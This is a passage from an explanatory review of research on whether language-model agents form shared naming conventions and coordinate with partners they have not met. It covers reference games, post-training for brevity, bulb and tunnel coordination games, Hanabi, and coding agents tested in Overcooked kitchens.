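The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In real human pairs, about one turn in five contained a shared expression, so the odds were 0.25. Dividing by the odds ratio of 6.85 gives odds of about 0.036, or roughly one turn in 28, for human pairs without a shared history. For the agents, the share was about 98% in both kinds of pair, and the interval for the odds ratio includes 1, which would mean no difference.

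The agents' long descriptions explain much of this, since their turns were about eight times as long as people's. In an invented example, 30 content words suit a figure and each speaker picks some at random. If both pick three, they share at least one word 28% of the time. This rises to more than 99.9% if both pick 12, even though neither has influenced the other. High overlap is therefore weak evidence of a pact unless a comparison shows that the overlap depends on the partner.

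For the same reason, the control can't rule out pacts between the agents. If artificial pairs already share words in 98% of turns, a real history can hardly raise the figure. The interval is also still compatible with a modest effect. Wang and colleagues also counted how much shared material the agents used, and real pairs used slightly more than artificial ones in the middle rounds.

Two features of the design may also exaggerate the contrast with people. The researchers matched agents on the exact piece but matched people only on its outline, so artificial human partners could be describing pieces of different colours. Real human sessions averaged 78 rounds, compared with ten for the artificial ones, so real partners had much longer to develop shared expressions. The gap between 6.85 and 1.26 is probably too large for these features to explain fully, but they do affect the exact figures.

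The other results don't rely on artificial pairs. Near the end of their sessions, people used about 30% of the content words they had started with, while agents still used about 90%. The agents chose correctly in 95% of rounds overall, but their mistakes became more common as the game went on. The agents had less opportunity to shorten their descriptions because a session stopped as soon as an agent revealed the target's label, so each piece came up 1.7 times per session on average, compared with 3.9 times for people. But people had already shortened their descriptions at the second mention, when the agents had hardly changed theirs.

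A more direct test would be to replace the partner halfway through, as Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark did. An agent that has formed a pact with its first partner should return to fuller descriptions for the newcomer, whereas an agent with a fixed style should carry on as before.

### Whether models are verbose because words are free

These models may lack an incentive to be brief, because writing 58 words instead of six takes a person more effort but is not penalised in the model. The small networks that Chaabouni and colleagues trained also produced long messages until the researchers penalised length.

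Wang and colleagues accept that this may explain why GPT-5's descriptions stay long. They argue that it doesn't explain why real partners' wording is no more alike than that of artificial partners, since a verbose speaker could still prefer words a partner had accepted. The argument is sound in principle, but their data offer little support for it because the overlap is already too close to its maximum to reveal such a preference.

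The prompting experiments are a better test of the reply that models can shorten their names but lack a reason to. When an instruction supplied that reason, copies of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 produced short, stable names and remained accurate, so the reply is largely right for pairs of copies. It does not account for the mixed pairs in Jones and colleagues' second experiment, which were as brief as human pairs but still misunderstood each other. It also does not explain why models fail to act on a general request to be concise. GPT-5.5 had that request and the full record of what its partner had understood, but it did not use the record to write less.

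### Training models to shorten and reuse names

Instead of telling a model to shorten its descriptions in each game, designers can train the habit into it. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, took examples from human dialogue. A program searched 2,000 television scripts for things that characters mention more than once and turned them into pairs of alternative continuations:

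- For a repeated mention, the preferred text used the shorter phrase from the script, and the rejected text used the long phrase from the first mention.
- For a first mention, the preferred text used the long phrase and the rejected text the short one, so that the model would not use shorthand with a partner who had never heard it.

The researchers also taught the model to write a special marker before each repeated mention. Training then compared the new model with the original. For a continuation y, let

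r(y) = β × log(probability of y in the new model / probability of y in the original),

where β is a constant. Training lowers the value of

σ(r(rejected text)) − σ(r(preferred text)),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The preferred text becomes more likely than it was and the rejected text less likely.

Hua and colleagues tested the result in a different kind of task. A speaker had to get a listener, GPT-4o-mini, to pick one of four everyday objects without using its name, and each object returned six times. The ordinary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not become more efficient. After training, Gemma-2-9b shortened its messages by 26%, from 42 characters to 31, and Llama-3.1-8b by 14%. Both also became more consistent in their wording and more accurate over the game, and their scores on a general test of ability hardly changed. People got down to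 17 characters, but this is a best case for cooperative human speakers because it excludes the 35.5% of participants who kept changing their wording, apparently because they thought the task required it.

In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to shorten its descriptions without using human examples of shortening. A speaker and a listener, both based on Gemma-3-12B, played games with four pictures. At every turn the speaker produced four descriptions of the target, and the listener guessed from each one. Training then favoured the shortest description that had led to a correct guess over every description that was longer or had failed. For example, if "man in red coat flying a kite" and "man in red coat" both worked but "man" did not, the speaker learned to prefer "man in red coat".

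This rule never compares a description with those from earlier rounds, so it doesn't directly require names to get shorter over time. A very short description will often fail at the first mention, when the listener has no history to interpret it with. Later the same few words can succeed, and the rule then favours them, so the speaker learns to shorten its descriptions once the listener has enough history to understand them.

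In tests with human listeners and new pictures, the trained speaker's messages were 41% shorter by the end of a game with photographs than at the start, and its success rate was 16% higher. With tangrams, messages were 29% shorter and success was 27% higher. By the fourth repetition, people responded 52% faster to photographs and 35% faster to tangrams.

Both parts of the rule, success and brevity, were necessary. A speaker trained only for success was more accurate with people, but during the game its messages with photographs got 7% longer and its accuracy didn't improve. A speaker trained only for brevity wrote short messages, but a simulated listener, GPT-5-mini, performed close to chance with them. Vaduguru and colleagues therefore rewarded something close to the least joint effort that Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs described, with the listener's understanding as a condition.

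The listeners in these experiments could only choose a picture, not question a description or offer a better one, so the trained speakers learned to shorten names but not to negotiate them. Hua and colleagues also point out that a speaker sometimes has to return to fuller wording when the listener is confused, which their examples do not cover. Every test game began with no history between the partners, so neither study shows whether a model would stop using short names established with one partner when another joins the conversation.

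## Language-model agents coordinating with agents they have not met

Partners in a naming task share a language, so the listener learns something even from a first description. But in the bulb game the light means nothing until both players give it the same meaning, and a language model that meets a stranger has to decide whether to risk using the light. Hayler and colleagues tested this in nine small cooperative games, mostly with models that are now about a year old. They used text agents, which read the rules and the game so far and choose each action themselves, and code agents, which read the rules once and write a program that can play either role. In the prompts, the researchers explained how they would pair the agents and asked for the best score with independent partners.

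### Two "natural" codes

In one bulb game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini acknowledged in its written reasoning that neither meaning of the light was better than the other. It considered removing the barrier for a guaranteed 5 points, but chose the chance of 10. It settled on "light on = cat", reasoning that an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2 called "light on = dog" the natural convention, reasoning that a light is an active warning. It guessed dog, which was wrong, and did not consider ending the game.

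Many models had no code. When the researchers asked each model 100 times for Alice's move, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light regardless of which animal they saw. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always removed the barrier. Several models changed their choices when the researchers renamed the signals "red light" and "blue light" or translated the rules into German, although the payoffs stayed the same.

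Code agents often relied on the order of words. Some matched the first animal with the first signal, so "on" meant cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so "off" meant cat. Alphabetical order is no more reliable, because in German the word for dog (*Hund*) comes before the word for cat (*Katze*).

Roles caused similar clashes. In one game, two players have to pass each other in a tunnel with a single narrow tile. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a program in which the player heading right waits, while GPT-5.2 wrote one in which the player heading right goes first. If these two programs meet, either both players wait or both try to enter and block each other.

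Shared habits sometimes help agents coordinate with partners they have not met. In a small card game called Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the first player can signal a card, 1 or 2, by playing A or C. Either of two opposite codes earns 10 if both players use it, and a safe option earns 8. Programs from different models averaged 9.53 because nearly all of them matched A with 1 and C with 2. An agent trained without any knowledge of the alphabet would have to choose the safe option and earn 8.

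### When the partner is a copy

A model with a stable idea of which code is natural should be able to use that code with another instance of itself. Hayler and colleagues therefore told the text agents that an identical model was playing the other role, but most coordinated worse. As Alice, GPT-5.2 went from removing the barrier about 75% of the time to about 5%, and otherwise turned the light on for both animals. Models playing Bob became more willing to guess.

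An agent that knows its partner is a copy has reason to trust the signal, but the signal is useful only if it depends on the animal. If the light is always on, Bob can only guess, and the pair would do better to remove the barrier. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception because it consistently used "on" for cat, which let it coordinate with itself without being told anything about its partner.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested copies of the same model more widely, using two-player games played once without communication. They told each of 13 models that the other player was running the same model. They scored joint results from −1 (worst) to 1 (best), with 0 set at the worst equilibrium in which both players follow the same strategy.

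Copies of the same model did well when both had to choose the same action. For example, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B scored 0.7–0.9 in a game where both players gain most by taking a risk together. But when the players had to choose different actions, several open models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5. Two identical reasoners tend to make the same choice, which fails in such a game. Some models also scored badly when both players wanted to match but one had to give up its preferred option.

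Two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, largely avoided this problem. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the game that required different actions. Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the other models' failures to the lack of any signal that distinguishes the copies, but they don't explain how these two succeeded without one. Every model also had the information that its partner was a copy, so the study can't show whether this information helped. In teams of two or three agents, most open models scored below 0 in most games, especially with three actions to choose from. The researchers did not test the commercial models in teams because of the cost.

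*The AI in the Mirror* (2025) reports that, when players had partly conflicting interests, telling models they were playing with themselves made them contribute more to a common pool in some conditions and less in others.

### A shared written definition of good coordination

Developers who can't agree on a convention might still agree on a general rule for choosing one. Hayler and colleagues call such a rule a coordination-friendly definition and put it in every agent's prompt. Their handwritten version tells an agent to avoid signalling conventions that an equivalent one could replace and role assignments that the players could just as well swap. This is close to the principle behind other-play, but it is stated in words, so the designer doesn't have to list the game's symmetries.

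The table shows average scores for two copies of a text agent without and with this definition.

| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bulb game, played once | −0.75 → 5.00 | 4.50 → 5.00 |
| Similar game with ten rounds | 95.80 → 50.00 | 82.71 → 50.00 |
| Brittle Bridge | −149.69 → −15.86 | −13.00 → −13.72 |

The definition worked every time in the single bulb game, where four different models, paired in every combination, always scored 5 with it. Examples of good play from three other games were much less reliable.

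In the ten-round game, the players learn the right answer after each round, so they can settle on a code and use it for the rest of the game. With the definition, they chose the safe 5 points in every round, for a total of 50. By the earlier calculation for repeated bulb games, trying a signal once and giving up if it fails would average 67.5 points. The definition did prevent bad failures, but these had occurred in only 4% of Grok's games and 16% of GPT-5.2's, so it was not worth using here.

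In Brittle Bridge, two players have to cross a bridge. If both are on it for more than one turn in a row, it collapses and they lose 1,000 points. A rule against arbitrary roles doesn't help in this game, because one player has to take the role of going first. Grok stopped breaking the bridge, but its failure rate rose from 14% to 30% because both players often waited for the other to go first.

The definition had less effect on code agents. In the bulb game, programs from different models improved from −0.51 to 4.46. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, they fell from 9.53 to 7.10 because the definition discouraged a code that nearly every model would have found.

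The researchers also had a program evolve definitions by proposing changes and keeping those that made independently written policies score better together. The best result was one sentence advising agents to prefer actions that remain reasonable under several interpretations by the partner. This sentence improved Grok's play as a text agent more than the handwritten definition did, and it gave modest gains when different models were paired. Neither definition helped text agents in a reduced form of Hanabi.

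### Agents that write and test programs

Chirra and colleagues gave newer models a way to test their programs before meeting a partner. They used standard coding tools, such as Codex and Claude Code, in the following loop:

1. The model reads the rules, the scoring and the format of each player's observations.
2. It writes a program for the players and runs it in games against itself.
3. It logs the reason for each change, the result, and why it kept or rejected the change.
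4. It revises the program for up to two hours, then submits the version it judges most likely to do well with independently written partners.

The model could not see the simulator's source code or use the internet, and the finished program played without calling the model. The model also had no access to future partners, so it could use self-play scores to check whether a program worked, but not whether an unfamiliar partner would understand it. The instructions warned against private conventions that succeed only when both roles use the same policy.

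Each model completed six runs, each in a new session without access to the others. The researchers reworded the prompt for each run but kept its meaning. With identical prompts, several runs might have agreed only because they took the same arbitrary code from the prompt's word order.

The next table gives scores for OvercookedV2 and for Yokai, in which players privately look at face-down cards and move them until each colour forms a connected group. Each cell lists a program's score with a copy of itself, then its score with programs from the same model's other runs. The last column gives the best score any earlier method in the comparison achieved with other runs.

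| Game | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 134 / 134 | 138 / 137 | 139 / 130 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 158 / 130 | 152 / 150 | 147 / 130 | 83 |
| Test-Time, simple | 174 / 172 | 161 / 155 | 172 / 168 | 7 |
| Test-Time, wide | 231 / 218 | 214 / 177 | 209 / 120 | 23 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 200 / 196 | 198 / 191 | 198 / 197 | 112 |
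| Demo Cook, wide | 212 / 203 | 213 / 211 | 202 / 193 | 62 |
| Yokai, 9 cards, perfect memory | 7.0 / 7.0 | 7.5 / 7.3 | 6.0 / 5.6 | 4.8 |
| Yokai, 9 cards, imperfect memory | 7.1 / 6.9 | 6.3 / 6.5 | 5.2 / 5.2 | 0.3 |
| Yokai, 16 cards, perfect memory | 8.4 / 8.0 | 8.2 / 8.0 | 6.1 / 4.2 | 0.0 |

The improvement is largest in the Test-Time kitchens, where partners must agree on a signal during the game. In the nine-card Yokai game with imperfect memory, the best programs also scored higher than pairs of people, who averaged 5.7 over 25 games. Programs written by different models also cooperated well, especially those by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

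Some conflicts remained, and Claude Opus 5 lost 89 points when paired with its other runs in the wide Test-Time kitchen. Weaker models did much worse. In the simple Test-Time kitchen, GPT-5.5 scored 127 with its own copy but 33 with other runs.

### Programs that change a failed signal

In the simple Test-Time kitchen, one cook knows the recipe and can place markers on three counters where the other cook sees them. A program written by Claude Fable 5.1 marks the top counter for the first recipe. For the second, it starts by marking the middle and bottom counters. The program clears the markers and tries another pattern if the pot is still empty 20 steps after the signal is complete, or if the partner starts with the wrong ingredient after the signal has been in place for 10 steps. It can switch up to four times per game.

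That sender changes its signal, but a program written by GPT-6 Astra adapts as both sender and cook. As sender, it records which ingredient the partner adds after each signal and reuses signals that worked. If the partner starts responding differently to a signal, the program discards the whole record and starts over. As cook, it can treat a change of signal during cooking as a correction. It then reverses its interpretation and can store the unwanted dish instead of delivering it.

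Another program, written by Claude Fable 5.1, can change who does what. If the cook never gets a usable signal, it leaves an empty plate on a shared counter. The partner, who can see the recipe, can then fill the plate with the right dish and hand it back for delivery.

According to the logs, Claude Fable 5.1 added one such switching rule after it wrote several alternative partners and found that some couldn't read a signal made of two markers. It then tested slower partners to check that the rule didn't abandon a good signal too soon. One kind of partner, which signalled by the number of markers instead of their positions, remained incompatible.

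These programs have code for renegotiating a signal, but we can't tell from the scores how often they need it. Claude Fable 5.1 lost only 2 points on average when paired with its other runs in this kitchen, and the penalty for a single wrong delivery is 20 points. Most pairs must therefore have started with compatible signals or corrected a misunderstanding before delivering anything. Chirra and colleagues did not remove the switching rules to measure their effect.

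### Hanabi with written conventions

Language models are trained on text about the conventions of human Hanabi players, but they can't tell which ones a partner will follow. In the reduced Hanabi game of Hayler and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro gave GPT-5.2 the hint "1" to point out a new, playable card. The hint also touched an older 1 that was already useless. GPT-5.2 assumed, as many human players do, that a partner hints only at useful cards, so it played the older 1 and lost the team's only life.

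Chirra and colleagues removed much of this uncertainty by giving coding agents the first level of the Hanabi community's published conventions, with worked examples. The agents turned the text into programs. These programs played with the AH2AC2 proxies and with Will-Hanabi, a program that follows those conventions, and a lost game counted as zero.

| Agent | Own copy | Other runs | AH2AC2 proxies | Will-Hanabi |
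|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, no written conventions | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| GPT-6 Astra, no written conventions | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with conventions | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Hybrid based on Claude Fable 5.1 | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |
| Hybrid based on GPT-6 Astra | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

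With the written conventions, Claude Fable 5.1's average score rose from 14.87 to 20.25 when paired with Will-Hanabi, which averages 21.05 with a copy of itself. But its score with the AH2AC2 proxies fell by more than a point. Those proxies learned from many people's games and may not follow this level of the convention system, so written conventions help most when the partner has the same text.

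The programs also learned the finesse, in which a hint about one card leads another player to play a different one. In three-player games, GPT-6 Astra's programs completed 32% of the available finesses with the conventions and none without them. Will-Hanabi completed 48%. Finesses were available on fewer than one turn in 200, so they probably contribute little to the average score.

Written programs still scored three or four points less with their own copies than agents trained by reinforcement learning. Chirra and colleagues suggest that it's hard to write rules for everything a long history of hints implies. A neural network can learn this over billions of moves of self-play, but self-play gives it no reason to choose the human conventions. Their hybrid method trains a network to minimise

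L = L_SP + λ × the average of −log π(a_code | h).

L_SP is the ordinary self-play loss, and π(a_code | h) is the probability that the network gives to the written program's move after history h. The second term is large when the network gives that move a low probability. With λ = 0.2, the program's choices steer the network towards the written conventions while self-play improves the rest of its play. The researchers also used the strong entropy bonus that had made separate training runs agree.

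In two-player games, the hybrids scored higher with Will-Hanabi than Will-Hanabi scores with itself. Their advantage over the written programs disappeared in the largest teams. With five players, the GPT-6 Astra hybrid scored 20.03 with Will-Hanabi, while the program scored 20.91.

### Why the two studies disagree

Hayler and colleagues found that language-model agents fail at very simple coordination, while Chirra and colleagues found that they outperform every earlier method in harder games. Part of the difference comes from newer models and repeated testing. To check this, Chirra and colleagues asked three models for a complete program in a single reply, as in the earlier study. In the simple Demo Cook kitchen, the single-reply programs from GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored 56, 88 and 151 when paired with other runs. The programs that the same models wrote with repeated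 testing scored 85, 174 and 191.

Across ten games and three models, tested programs did better than single replies in 25 of 30 comparisons. The first program a coding agent submitted, before any test results, beat the single reply in only eight, so the benefit came from the feedback, not the coding tools alone. But the model also matters a great deal, since GPT-6 Astra's single replies beat the best reinforcement-learning method in nine of the ten games.

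But newer models are not always safer partners. As a text agent playing Alice, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the barrier in only 6–11% of bulb games, far less often than the older GPT-5.2. More reasoning raised Claude Opus 5's removal rate from 0% to 74%. But it lowered GPT-5 mini's average score from 3.23 to 0.86, because the model more often assumed a shared convention that did not exist.

Some of the difference must also come from the task. GPT-5.6 Sol's single-reply programs scored 130 with other runs in the simple Grounded Coordination kitchen, where pressing a button is the equivalent of removing the barrier. Pressing the button loses 5 points, but each correct dish earns 20 and a game is long enough for many dishes. In the bulb game, the safe choice halves the only prize. Chirra and colleagues did not run their coding agents on the bulb game, so it isn't clear whether testing would have led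 the agents to remove the barrier.

The objective also affects what stronger models get better at. In a further experiment, Chirra and colleagues asked models only for the highest self-play score in the six kitchens and automatically kept the program that achieved it. Stronger models scored higher with their own copies, but the gap between those scores and their scores with other runs was also larger. When the goal was to do well with strangers, stronger models did better with strangers. Greater ability thus makes a model better at exploiting private conventions if those conventions raise its score.

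### Does shared pretraining explain the results?

All these models learned from similar text, so two programs might agree because the models that wrote them had memorized the same solution or have the same habits. Chirra and colleagues checked for memorized solutions by asking four models about OvercookedV2. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens or describe what made them difficult. The two Claude models named all six, but no model could draw a kitchen exactly.

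The researchers also designed two new kitchens, Block Grid and Pipeline Cook. When paired with partners from other runs, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 66 and 77 in these kitchens, compared with 31 and 36 for ordinary self-play agents. GPT-6 Astra also did well in the six kitchens it could not name, so memorised solutions probably do not explain most of its success.

Shared habits are harder to rule out. The program by Claude Fable 5.1 paired the first recipe with the top counter, which a model can do without knowing the kitchen. Rewording the prompts left the map and the numbering of the recipes unchanged, so the runs had common labels to build on. Other-play assumes that strangers don't have such labels. Shared habits can produce near-perfect agreement between different models, as in Tiny Hanabi Fixed, but they can also conflict, as in the bulb game.

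Hanabi gives clearer evidence that prior knowledge helps. The four models earned 83–89% of the available points when asked to recall the first-level conventions, though they applied them correctly in only 42–75% of worked examples. Without any written conventions, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 14.87 with Will-Hanabi, probably by using some of what it had read about how people play, while agents trained without human data scored below 6. Even older models cooperated fairly smoothly with different models. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), teams that combined one Grok 3 Mini with copies of the weaker o4-mini scored between the two models' self-play averages.

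This knowledge helps with a partner who has the same background, and people rely on theirs in the same way. But runs of a single model have unusually similar backgrounds. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions in which players try to pick the same answer without communicating. Models from one family matched more often than models from different families. A mixed group of open models did about as well as people on questions from an Amsterdam experiment, but clearly worse on a set from Nottingham, where the best answer more often depended on cultural associations.

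Agreement between Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra is therefore better evidence of coordination with strangers than agreement between two runs of either model. Scores with Will-Hanabi and the AH2AC2 proxies are even better evidence, because those partners are not language models. Chirra and colleagues did not test the kitchen programs with people or with agents trained by other methods, whose first signals might be different.
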